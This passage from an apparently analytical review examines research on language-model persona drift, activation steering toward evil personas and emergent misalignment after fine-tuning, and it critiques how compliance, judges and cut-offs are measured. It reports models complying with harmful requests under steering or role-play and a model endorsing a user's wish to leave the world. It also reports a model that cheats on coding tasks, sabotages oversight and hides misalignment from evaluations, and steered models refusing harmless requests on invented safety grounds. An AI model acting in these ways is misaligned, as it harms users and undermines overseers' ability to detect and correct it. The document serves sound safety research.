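Lu and colleagues also measured projections without steering, in conversations from four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI. For each domain, they invented five users with 20 topics each, and a second language model played the user for up to 15 turns. They repeated these 100 conversations per domain with three different models as the user.

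On average, all three models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with coding and drifted away in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. They were mostly stable when helping with writing, though Gemma drifted somewhat, perhaps because users asked for particular creative voices. Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations.

Anthropic's summary of the research describes the models as steadily drifting in the therapy and philosophy conversations. The averages do look steady, but they could also look steady if every conversation contained a sudden jump. Suppose 100 conversations start with a projection of 20, and at each turn from the second to the eleventh, ten more of them drop to 0 and stay there. The average falls by 2 points per turn and reaches 10 at turn 6, although no conversation ever has a projection of 10.

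The spread of the projections at each turn would distinguish the two cases. At turn 6 in this example, half of the conversations are at 20 and half at 0, whereas under a shared gradual drift most would be near 10. The average can also change because some conversations end early. The researchers included a turn if at least ten conversations reached it, so later averages may include fewer conversations than earlier ones. If the conversations that ended early had higher projections than the rest, the average would fall even if no model had changed.

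Individual conversations provide some evidence of gradual drift. In one, a simulated user became attached to Llama, which was cautious at first, later claimed to have a special relationship with the user, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues report that the projection decreased slowly over this conversation. They chose the case to illustrate harm, so it doesn't show how common slow drift is. They also averaged the projection over all the tokens in each reply, which would smooth out a change of character halfway through.

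Coding conversations may not stay stable beyond 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models as coding agents in much longer sessions, and measured drift in behaviour instead of projections. It also examined more closely when drift began, using sessions of up to 1,500 agent steps. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

### What the latest message predicts

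To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then used linear regression to predict the position of the model's next reply on the axis from each embedding. The embeddings explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in the change in position from the previous reply.

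The researchers conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on the latest message and less on its previous position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept models near the Assistant end. Messages that disclosed emotional distress, or pressed the model to describe its inner experience, led to low projections. If so, a sudden move along the axis may follow from a sudden change in what the user asks for. For example, the projection could drop sharply when a user turns from a software bug to the model's feelings, even if the model has not reached a tipping point.

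The conversation with the information broker fits this account. Qwen's projection fell when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for explanations. After enough explanations, the projection returned to the Assistant's normal range.

The regression is weaker evidence because an embedding also encodes the subject of the conversation. If projections averaged 10 in coding conversations and −10 in therapy, with a standard deviation of 8 within each, a regression that used only the domain would explain 61 per cent of the variation in position, which is within the reported range. It would not show how the effects of different messages in the same conversation compare. Lu and colleagues note that a user's message depends on what came before it. Sending the same message after different conversations would separate its effect from that of the earlier conversation.

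The regression predicted the change in projection from the new message alone, but the change also depends on where the model started. A message that reliably brings the model to a projection of 5 lowers the projection by 15 if it was at 20, but raises it by 3 if it was at 2. The low R² of 0.10 therefore does not mean that shifts are unpredictable, and a forecast that also used the previous position might do much better.

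### Projection and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position predicts how often it gives harmful answers. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and measured the projection of each reply. They then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and recorded the share of harmful answers. This share tended to be higher the further the first reply was from the Assistant, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

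A correlation of that size means that a straight-line fit accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harm. Sampling error explains little of the rest, because a rate based on 440 independent answers has a standard error of at most 2.4 percentage points. The role itself makes a large difference, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel despite their similar projections. The harmful question may also have shifted the model before it answered, and the projection would not reflect that shift because the researchers took it from the previous turn.

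The result is useful for groups of conversations, and it is more informative at the Assistant end of the axis than at the other. Replies near that end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so a high projection is reassuring. A low projection is a reason to look more closely, but many characters far from the Assistant are harmless.

The correlation could be similar whether harm increases gradually along the axis or starts at a particular point. Suppose roles are spread evenly along the axis, and each gives harmful answers to either 40 per cent of the questions or none. If none of the roles in the half of the axis nearer the Assistant are harmful and 50 per cent of those in the further half are, the correlation is 0.50. If the share of harmful roles instead rises steadily from zero at the Assistant end to 80 per cent at the far end, the correlation is 0.47. Both correlations are within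 the reported range, although only the first case has a threshold.

Steering is better evidence that the axis has a causal effect on harm. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. These prompts drew harmful responses between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate, mostly by making the models give harmless answers rather than refuse. Steering away increased it slightly.

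Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern in nine languages with a different role-play prompt. The rate of harmful assistance was 51.1 per cent without steering, 22.9 per cent when steering towards the Assistant at a strength of 0.75, and 57.7 per cent when steering away from it at 0.5. Their judge rated harm from 0 to 3, but they counted only replies that scored 3, meaning clear and useful help, so changes lower on the scale do not affect the rate.

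### A cut-off that does not create a jump

Lu and colleagues used the projection to limit drift as well as to measure it. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum projection τ and changes the activation h according to

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. If τ is 10, an activation at 12 stays where it is, one at 9.9 moves up by 0.1, and one at 4 moves up by 6. The correction starts at a cut-off but grows from zero, so two activations on either side of the cut-off receive almost the same treatment. A filter that blocked every reply below 10 would treat them as opposites. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

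The same cut-off is misleading when used as a yes-or-no test of whether a model is in its default persona. Lu and colleagues set the cap at the 25th percentile of projections from their role-play and default replies, which is close to the average for the Assistant, so even a small shift from the English default can fall below it. When Yoo and colleagues applied the English cap to Qwen's default persona in 30 other languages, all 30 fell below it, but by very different distances. The distances were generally larger for languages with fewer pages on the web, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between a language's share of web pages and its position on the axis.

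## Refusal and compliance under an evil persona

A model usually either refuses a harmful request or helps with it, so evaluators often record yes or no and report the share of requests the model complies with. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for a model steered under an evil persona, along with graded ratings of how evil its replies sound. After a small increase in steering strength, the compliance rate rises from 0 to 95 per cent and the mean rating from 3.14 to 4.9. The experiment does not establish that compliance jumps while the persona changes more gradually, although the results look that way.

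### A direction for preferences

The steering vector in this experiment comes from research on how a model represents its preference for some tasks over others, not from evil texts. The researchers repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks and had it choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. From the choices, the researchers estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses that task.

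They then used linear regression to predict each task's utility from the model's activations at the token that ends the user's message. The regression weights form a direction in the activations, which the researchers call the preference vector. Its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks and at 0.83 with those of tasks on new topics.

The vector also affects choices in Gemma. The researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, measuring its strength as a fraction of the average activation size. As the strength rose from −0.06 to 0.06, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1 to 99 per cent. However, removing the direction from the activations left 98 to 99 per cent of choices unchanged, so the model can choose without it. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a vector found the same way predicted utilities well, but steering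 with it had almost no effect.

Gilg and colleagues created the evil persona by putting a description of a sadistic character before the user's request. They compared harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, each followed by a reply that carried out the task. Under the Assistant persona, the preference vector scored the harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones, but under the evil persona it scored them 1.15 points higher. The vector therefore seems to track what the current persona prefers, and the researchers expected steering along it to strengthen whichever persona was active.

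### Two measures at two strengths

The main results for free-text replies are:

| Measure | Persona | Strength 0 | Strength 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | evil | 0% | 95% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Assistant | 0% | 45% |
| Rated evilness | evil | 3.14 | 4.9 |
| Rated evilness | Assistant | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The compliance rate under the evil persona comes from replies to harmful requests, while the rise in evilness comes from replies to questions that invite the model to reflect on itself. Steering may affect the two sets of replies at different strengths, so the figures don't show how evil the model sounded when it started to comply.

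The rating also had less room to rise than compliance, which started at the bottom of its range. The rating scale appears to run from 1 to 5, so 3.14 is already just over halfway up and 4.9 is nearly at the top. If the persona kept getting more evil beyond strength 0.03, the rating could hardly rise any further.

Part of the rise in the rating may reflect fewer refusals. Although the researchers describe the self-reflection questions as having nothing to refuse, the model could still refuse the instruction to be evil. They publish two replies to the question of what makes a meaningful life. Without steering, the model refused to play a sadistic character and wrote about empathy and growth. At strength 0.05, it answered in character and praised well-timed misfortune. If the judge gave 1 to every refusal and 5 to every reply in character, a mean of 3.14 would mean that 46.5 per cent of replies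 were refusals, and a mean of 4.9 that 2.5 per cent were. The rating would then only measure how often the model refused, much as the altruism rating in the Prisoner's Dilemma mostly counted cooperative replies. The spread of the individual ratings would show how close the real data are to this extreme case.

The standard set of strengths also has no points between 0 and 0.03. It continues to 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10, but the researchers report these ratings only up to 0.05 because the replies become much less coherent beyond that. That leaves two positive strengths, too few to tell a steep rise in compliance from a discontinuous one. A finer series is feasible, since the researchers used strengths of 0.01 and 0.02 when they tested choices between tasks.

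### Does compliance follow from the persona?

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the change in compliance is "downstream of the persona shift, not a separate effect". The best evidence is that the same steering raised compliance much more under the evil persona than under the Assistant. If the vector simply switched off refusals, we might expect similar rates under both personas. The vector also has no evil content of its own, since the Assistant's evilness stayed at the bottom of the scale at every steering strength.

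But the Assistant's results also count against the claim. Its compliance rose from 0 to 45 per cent without any increase in how evil it sounded, and reached 65 per cent at strength 0.05. Steering can therefore make the model comply with many harmful requests without making it sound evil. The persona could explain at most the further 50 points at strength 0.03.

Even those 50 points may not come from a larger effect of steering. The evil prompt could make compliance somewhat more likely from the start, but still too rare to observe. In the following invented case, steering adds exactly the same amount to the log-odds of compliance under both personas:

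| Strength | Assistant, log-odds | Assistant, compliance | Evil, log-odds | Evil, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.2 | 0.03% | −5.1 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | −5.5 | 0.4% | −2.4 | 8% |
| 0.02 | −2.9 | 5% | 0.3 | 57% |
| 0.03 | −0.2 | 45% | 2.9 | 95% |

The gap in log-odds stays at about 3.1, but the gap in compliance grows from under 1 to about 50 percentage points. A researcher who stopped at 0.01 would see two personas that nearly always refuse and might conclude that the evil prompt makes little difference.

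The straight lines in this case cannot continue far beyond a strength of 0.03, because at 0.05 they would put the Assistant's compliance at 99 per cent, well above the reported 65 per cent. The real log-odds may level off, or some requests may need much stronger steering than others. Separate curves for each request would distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers' explanation of their own example also suggests that the refusal disappears first, and that its loss makes the evil persona visible. They write that the safety-trained refusal character dominates without steering, and that positive steering suppresses the refusal and lets the evil voice through. The persona may still affect what the model does next, but the example does not show that a change of persona caused the refusal to disappear.

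The vector might instead make the model follow instructions more closely, which would increase both evilness and compliance because the prompt tells the model to be evil. But Gilg and colleagues found the vector without any persona prompt, and strongly steering the Assistant in either direction could produce refusals. Negative steering made it refuse harmless requests on invented safety grounds, while positive steering sometimes made it turn down work as beneath it. These results make it unlikely that the vector only increases instruction-following, but they don't show whether it changes the persona or weakens the tendency to refuse.

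To separate a change in character from the loss of refusals, a researcher could start the model's reply with the same sentence in the evil character's voice at every steering strength and let the model continue. If rated evilness still rose with steering strength, steering would be changing the character as well as removing refusals. If it stayed constant, most of the original rise probably came from replies that no longer opened with a refusal.

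### How opening words commit a reply

The first words of a refusal shape the rest of the reply, as an opening Yes or No does. The model tends to continue as it began, either declining with reasons and safer alternatives or giving the answer.

Suppose a model goes on to help in 2 per cent of replies that open with a refusal and 96 per cent of all other replies. If q is the probability of a refusing opening, the compliance rate is 0.02q + 0.96(1−q). When q falls from 0.51 to 0.49, compliance rises only from 48 to 50 per cent if the model samples its tokens at random. Under greedy decoding, the same change can switch the reply from a full refusal to a full answer.

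Commitment also keeps mixed replies rare. Imagine a reply of ten sentences, each of which helps with the request half the time. If the sentences were independent, only one reply in 512 would be entirely helpful or entirely unhelpful. If the opening determined the rest, every reply would be one or the other. The average amount of help is the same in both cases, but a yes-or-no verdict discards much more information when the sentences are independent. When the opening determines the rest, the evaluator's choice of cut-off hardly matters, because few replies lie near it.

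So a compliance rate can be a better summary than a cut-off on a trait score. Commitment explains why two replies to the same request can differ so much, but it does not by itself explain why most replies switch as the strength rises from 0 to 0.03.

The first word may also express a choice that the network has already made. Gilg and colleagues tested this by giving a model the same pair of tasks in both orders, copying the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into the other, and checking whether the model switched its choice. It switched in 57 per cent of cases when they copied all layers. Copying a single layer switched the choice more than half the time between layers 28 and 34 but almost never from layer 35 onwards, which suggests that the network has used the information by then. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and it concerns choices between tasks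 rather than refusals. If refusals work similarly, the opening words reflect an earlier decision and then keep the rest of the reply consistent with it.

### Refusal rates and log-probabilities

A researcher could follow the change more closely by measuring the probability of a refusing opening directly. The probability of an opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, the opening has a probability of about 0.51. Adding the probabilities of several refusing openings gives an estimate of q, provided that none of them is the beginning of another.

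This measure would be most useful where nearly every reply is a refusal. In the invented case above, the evil persona and the Assistant differ by 3.1 in log-odds without steering, but 100 replies from each could hardly distinguish them. Log-probabilities would show this difference without sampling. Measuring them with steering at 0.01 and 0.02 as well would show whether steering has a larger effect under the evil persona or the two lines only start at different heights.

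The list of openings has to fit the persona, however. In the published example, the evil reply starts with a stage direction about an exhale and a chuckle. A comparison between "I cannot" and "Sure" would miss this opening, so it is safer to compare refusing openings with all others. Even then, a refusal in unfamiliar words or the incoherent text that strong steering can produce would be counted as a non-refusal, lowering the log-odds of refusal although the model has not complied.

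The opening of a reply is also a poor guide to partial compliance. A reply can start by agreeing and then leave out the dangerous part, or start with a warning and then give full instructions. Only a judge that reads the whole reply can catch these cases, and it needs labels between refusal and full help to record them.

Refusals in character are even harder to classify, because neither compliance nor the probability of refusal identifies the speaker. A villain who declines a request out of contempt has refused without becoming the Assistant. Yoo and colleagues accounted for this by instructing their role-play judge to give the top role-playing score to a reply that declines to answer but keeps the role's identity. The steered Assistant, in contrast, complied with harmful requests without sounding evil. A study of persona change therefore needs to label each reply for both who is speaking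 and whether the reply helps. If Gilg and colleagues had recorded both labels for the harmful requests at closely spaced steering strengths, they could have checked whether the evil voice usually appears before compliance.

### Is the strength at which refusals change stable?

In Gemma, the crossover point for compliance depends on the persona. It lies between strengths of 0 and 0.03 under the evil persona and probably between 0.03 and 0.05 under the Assistant, whose compliance rose from 45 to 65 per cent over that range. A single figure for the strength at which the model stops refusing would be wrong for at least one persona.

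The crossover may also vary with the language of the request. In their steering experiment with a role-play prompt, Yoo and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages and adjusted the steering to the average size of the activations in each language. Their harmful-assistance rates are averages over the nine languages, so they could combine results from languages in which the model switches abruptly at different steering strengths.

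Without steering, Chinese differed sharply from the other languages. None of the Chinese replies received the top harm score, while the average over all nine languages was 51.1 per cent, so the other eight must have averaged about 57 per cent. Chinese was far below the crossover point, and the others were, on average, slightly above it.

Yoo and colleagues also asked whether the model has less far to move in languages with little text on the web. For every unsteered reply with the top harm score, they measured the distance along the English Assistant Axis from the default persona in the same language. As a share of the average size of the activations, the mean distance was 0.080 (95 per cent interval 0.066 to 0.094) in two languages with plenty of text, 0.072 in three with a moderate amount, and 0.057 (0.041 to 0.070) in three with little. This fits the idea that a smaller push is enough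 in the last group, but the estimates are uncertain because there are so few languages, and the intervals for the first and last groups overlap slightly.

These distances cover only harmful replies, so they don't show where the crossover point is. Refusals to the same requests might be almost as far from the default persona, since they also follow the role-play prompt. The prompt also restricts how replies may be worded, so it could make the model less likely to open with a refusal without changing its persona much.

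Steering away from the Assistant with an axis built from the language of the request produced a harmful-assistance rate 2.1 percentage points higher than steering with the English axis, a small difference compared with the gap between Chinese and the other languages. To find out whether the crossover differs between languages, researchers would need a separate curve for each one, with steering strengths close enough together to show where half the replies comply.

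## Personas acquired through fine-tuning

Unlike steering and role-play prompts, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the new behaviour persists without further intervention. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on insecure code or reckless financial advice acquires a broadly malicious persona. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, linked the effect in GPT-4o to an internal "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Researchers have often described the change as sudden. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, call it a "snap" in the model's behaviour and ask how robust it is.

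### Training a model back and forth

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky and a safe answer. Training had three phases, either risky-safe-risky ("bad-good-bad") or safe-risky-safe ("good-bad-good"). They wanted to test whether a model's training history affects how easily it changes again. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters. One version had a single minimal adapter, and the other had larger adapters throughout the network.

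During training they asked the model eight harmless questions, drew 50 replies to each, and had GPT-4o-mini score every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which are the usual cut-offs. Without the coherence cut-off, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* explains, the misalignment rate would rise whenever the model became less fluent, because a judge may give garbled text a low alignment score.

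The misalignment rate spiked as soon as the model began training on risky advice. After the switch to safe advice, the rate fell sharply within five steps (40 examples), less than 1 per cent of a phase. The model then stayed aligned through a second phase of risky training, so the safe advice seemed to have made it resistant.

This immunity depended on the length of the training answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, a second phase of risky training made the model misaligned again. They report in the abstract that the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but in the results section they describe only the loss of immunity in any detail.

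The "mirage" here differs from the one Schaeffer and colleagues described. They rescored the same outputs with another metric, whereas Rao and colleagues kept the metric and changed the training data. The result suggests that counting examples may misstate the amount of training, because 40 long answers give the model more text to learn from than 40 short ones, although the researchers did not test this explanation. Realignment was also quick in another study, in which Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce misalignment to 0.1 per cent in a GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code.

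### Scores before the cut-off

Rao and colleagues' LLM judge scored alignment from 0 to 100, and its verdicts became binary only when they applied the cut-offs. Yet they describe the verdicts of LLM judges as binary and argue that alignment, by definition, has no continuous, smooth and calibrated metric. They are right that nobody has calibrated these scores, but an uncalibrated scale can still record intermediate values, so they could have plotted the mean alignment score from the same data. *Position* had an even finer measure, an average over the judge's token probabilities, but applied the same two cut-offs to it.

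The choice of cut-off affects when misalignment seems to begin. In the following invented case, the judge uses only four alignment scores:

| Training step | Replies scoring 90 | Scoring 60 | Scoring 35 | Scoring 20 | Mean score | Share below 30 | Share below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90 | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0% | 80 | 0% | 5% |
| 50 | 45% | 33% | 20% | 2% | 68 | 2% | 22% |
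| 75 | 30% | 25% | 35% | 10% | 56 | 10% | 45% |
| 100 | 20% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 45 | 30% | 65% |

If onset means the first checkpoint with more than 6 per cent of replies misaligned, it comes at step 75 with a cut-off of 30 and at step 50 with a cut-off of 40. The mean score has already dropped by 10 points at step 25. With the lower cut-off, the misalignment rate rises by 0, 2, 8 and 20 points at successive checkpoints, so the change looks late and accelerating, even though the mean falls by 10 to 12 points at each checkpoint.

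Real scores are sensitive to the cut-off in the same way. When *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* moved the cut-off from 20 to 40, the measured reduction in misalignment grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points, because the training had mostly affected replies that scored between 20 and 40. The coherence cut-off also matters because, as Domingues and colleagues point out, raising it changes which replies enter the calculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) set it at 99 instead of the usual 50 in some experiments.

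A cut-off also hides changes among the replies that pass it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained one copy of GPT-4o on insecure code and another on secure code. On the eight standard questions, 7.5 per cent of the insecure model's replies scored below 30 and so counted as misaligned, compared with 0.2 per cent of the secure model's. The mean scores were 84.1 and 95.7. Even if every misaligned reply had scored zero, the insecure model's other replies would have averaged only about 91. So the replies that counted as aligned were also less aligned than the secure model's, by around five points or more.

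A researcher who tracked only refusals would have missed nearly all of this, because the acquired persona appears mainly in harmful answers to harmless questions. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the insecure model refused 98.1 per cent of the time and the secure model 99.0 per cent. Rao and colleagues tried the same test and also found no strong signal.

### One set of replies, three judges

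Changing the judge can have as large an effect as moving the cut-off. In *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, three judges used the usual cut-offs to assess the same 400 replies from a model trained on risky financial advice. Of the replies it could score, GPT-4o classified 9.85 per cent as misaligned, compared with 5.75 per cent for GPT-OSS and 0.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous when its rate of misaligned replies crosses 6 per cent. The first judge would put this model over that threshold, the second just under it and the third far below it. If the judges disagreed in the same way throughout training, their scores would give three different onsets for the same replies. The researchers chose 6 per cent because it lies between the noise they expect from 72 replies, about 1.4 per cent, and the level at which misalignment becomes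 noticeable, about 8 per cent. With 72 replies, the fifth misaligned reply crosses the threshold.

The audit is small, covering only one model and one set of replies. One person checked 100 of the replies by hand, deliberately including many on which the judges disagreed. The audit shows that the judges disagree but does not establish which of them is right.

Judges also disagree when they give graded scores. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, had GPT-5.4 rate the evilness of replies from 0 to 100 and compared 200 of the ratings with their own. The rank correlation was 0.60, and GPT-5.4's agreement with two other judge models was about the same. But scores from a consistently stricter judge can still show the same shape of change, as long as they are not reduced to yes or no.

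### Steep changes in graded scores

Some fine-tuning curves stay steep even when no cut-off is applied to the scores. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or mathematical data that was normal, mildly bad or strongly bad, and tested the model every two training steps. GPT-4.1-mini rated how evil the replies were from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged over its token probabilities without applying a cut-off.

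In the medical runs, the evil score began to rise at steps 14 to 16, within the first 3 to 4 per cent of training. By step 20 it had reached 31 with the mildly bad data and 47 with the strongly bad data. With the strongly bad data, it rose roughly 16 to 24 points from one measurement to the next. The model trained on normal data stayed near zero.

This is much better evidence of a rapid change than a misalignment rate would be, but it does not show that the change was discontinuous. Two steps of training can change the weights considerably, and the researchers could have looked at every step. The published results also include only mean scores, which could come from a mixture of harmless and extremely malicious replies.

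The word "onset" can also make different changes sound alike. Park and colleagues put the onset of evil at steps 160 to 186 in the mathematical runs, far later than in the medical runs. But the evil score in the mathematical runs never reached 0.75 out of 100, so the persona hardly appeared in them, although someone comparing only the onset steps might think the same persona had appeared later.

Schreiber and Goldstein found another steep decline in a graded score. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 for 40 steps and had a judge score its completions of 240 unfinished sentences from 0 to 10. In one run, the gap in alignment between the versions trained on insecure and secure code stayed near zero until step 8, then widened sharply. By then the model had already learned 93 per cent of the insecure coding task.

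They also checked whether the type of score affects which models count as misaligned. Mean scores and the share of scores below 3 gave the same classification in all 23 cases. This is reassuring about the final models, but two scores can classify a model the same way and still differ in how they show it changing.

Their method of dating the change also introduces a cut-off. They define the last safe checkpoint as the last one at which the insecure and secure models do not differ significantly. Significance depends on the number of replies. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 3 and the insecure model's mean fell by 0.1 per step from the start, the gap would be on the edge of significance after about three steps with 720 replies per model, and after about ten with 72. The smaller study would therefore seem to find a longer safe period. The last safe checkpoint can also vary between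 runs. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in another.

The choice of horizontal axis can also make a gradual change look abrupt, because the amount a model learns per training step varies. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 per cent of the default, the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the task, while misalignment fell by 76.5 per cent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) plots graded alignment scores against the model's prediction error on the training task instead of the number of steps. In most cases misalignment increased logarithmically as the error fell, with some fluctuation. Sometimes the error dropped quickly and then levelled off, so a smooth relationship between misalignment and error would look like an early jump when plotted against training steps.

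This could be consistent with the late decline in DeepSeek-V3.1, which came after the model had learned most of the task. If misalignment depends on the logarithm of the error, a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 matters as much as a drop from 2 to 1, so small improvements late in training could bring large changes in persona. Plotting the DeepSeek scores against the error would test this.

### Activations that move before behaviour

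Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with insecure code it appeared only at 75 per cent. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still zero.

An exploratory experiment on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave a similar result. When 5 per cent of the training data was bad medical advice, the activations drifted 28 per cent as far as they did when all of it was, but the judges saw no clear signal until the share reached at least 50 per cent. The drift is the distance between the activations of two separately trained models, which may differ somewhat even without bad data. Wang and colleagues' result is easier to interpret because they measured a specific feature that also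 induces misalignment when they steer with it.

The activations alone do not show that the persona changes gradually and the judge detects it late. As a feature rises steadily, the network's bad behaviour could rise steadily too, or the network could behave normally until the feature reached some level and then change abruptly. In both cases, the feature would rise before the judge detected bad behaviour.

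Counting malicious replies may not distinguish the two cases, because such replies can remain too rare to appear in a sample even while their log-odds rise steadily, as can also happen under steering. Graded scores, or the probabilities of particular malicious replies, would be more informative than measuring the feature further.

The percentages are not comparable either. Activations that have moved 28 per cent of the full distance do not make a model 28 per cent malicious. Part of the movement may reflect the subject or style of the training data, and behaviour need not change in proportion to distance.

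However, a model can score zero on a misalignment evaluation even though its behaviour has changed. Wang and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight, yet it scored zero on their main evaluation. *Conditional misalignment* similarly reports that common countermeasures can hide misaligned behaviour until something in the context triggers it. In such cases, the activations may seem to change before the behaviour only because the evaluation questions did not elicit the changed behaviour.

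Rao and colleagues looked for a transition in the weights instead. At each training step, they measured the cosine similarity between two directions, one from the adapter's current weights to its weights five steps earlier and the other to its weights five steps later. The similarity is −1 if training is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has completely reversed. Turner and colleagues, who had developed the measure, reported a sharp turn associated with the onset of misalignment.

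In the first risky phase, Rao and colleagues also found a spike, near step 200, but it did not match the changes in the misalignment rate. Later phases had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A change in the direction the weights are moving is therefore an unreliable sign that the persona is changing. The result does not rule out an abrupt change in behaviour, because a malicious answer can become more likely than a harmless one while the weights move in a straight line.

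### Measuring personas instead of harm

A misalignment rate measures how often a model gives malicious replies, but not whether it can still play different characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages this ability. They asked models to answer a moral values questionnaire as each of 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. In each role, the model rated 30 statements from 0 to 5, repeating each rating ten times.

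The researchers calculated two numbers from the ratings. Susceptibility, S, measures how much the characters differ from one another. It is the standard deviation of the characters' mean ratings for each statement, averaged over statements. Robustness, R, measures how consistently a character repeats its answers. It is one divided by the average standard deviation of the ten repeats.

Across four models, training on insecure code raised S by 70 per cent on average and lowered R by 75 per cent. Training on secure code lowered R by 60 per cent, so most of the loss in R comes from fine-tuning in general. But when answers varied after secure training, they mostly moved by a single point on the scale, whereas after insecure training they often moved by two or more.

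The models had become more extreme, so the higher S does not mean richer characters. GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after secure training and 73 per cent after insecure training. On a personality questionnaire, the share of extreme ratings rose from 30 to 60 per cent after insecure training and fell slightly after secure training. A general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation, since the models showed no detectable decline on a broad test of knowledge.

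This polarisation limits what a graded questionnaire can show about gradual change. As with the altruism ratings in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mean of such answers mainly shows how often the model chooses one extreme over the other.

The sampling temperature of 0.1 probably exaggerates the effect. As with the yes-or-no questions, a low temperature magnifies small differences in probability. Repeated answers therefore vary mainly when the most likely ratings are almost tied, and a small shift in probabilities can change R considerably. Recording the probabilities of all six ratings would show the size of the shift directly.

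S also does not detect the loss of distinctions between characters when nearly all of them give the same answer. Costa and Vicente included DeepSeek-V3.1 in an earlier version of the study but later excluded it because secure training damaged it almost as much as insecure training. After insecure training, 75 per cent of its ratings were 5, yet S barely changed.

Costa and Vicente measured the models only before and after fine-tuning, so their results cannot show whether the collapse is gradual. The results do raise doubts about what the models have changed into. When the original models played toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness fell. After insecure training, the models kept those ratings high when answering as themselves, and most also raised their ratings for other values, such as authority and purity. None of the eight toxic characters tested matched this profile.

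Li and colleagues also argue against a general evil persona. Models trained on insecure code gave more evil replies to questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's activations. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.75. When the original models were just told to be evil, it averaged −0.08, but it varied widely between models, with −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma. In Olmo, the instruction produced nearly the same pattern as fine-tuning, which gave −0.65.

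If misalignment does depend on distance from the training data, different questions could reach their crossover points at different stages of training, and reporting a single onset for the whole model would hide this. In Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of the two GPT-4o models, the alignment gap was 32 points for "What is your wish?" and 2 points for a question from a user who has had enough of her husband.

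## Which signs of an abrupt change do not depend on the metric

The point at which a persona seems to appear can depend on the question, the judge and the cut-off. To show that a change is abrupt, a researcher needs evidence that holds when these choices change. A steep curve is not enough, because its steepness depends on the units of both axes.

### Steepness and the choice of units

Suppose the log-odds of a persona-matching answer rise by 2 each time the number of examples in the prompt doubles, from −4 with one example to 4 with sixteen. The table gives the average rate of change between neighbouring measurements in four units.

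| Examples | Log-odds per doubling | Probability per doubling | Log-odds per example | Probability per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 10 points | 2 | 10 points |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 38 points | 1 | 19 points |
| 4 to 8 | 2 | 38 points | 0.5 | 10 points |
| 8 to 16 | 2 | 10 points | 0.25 | 1 point |

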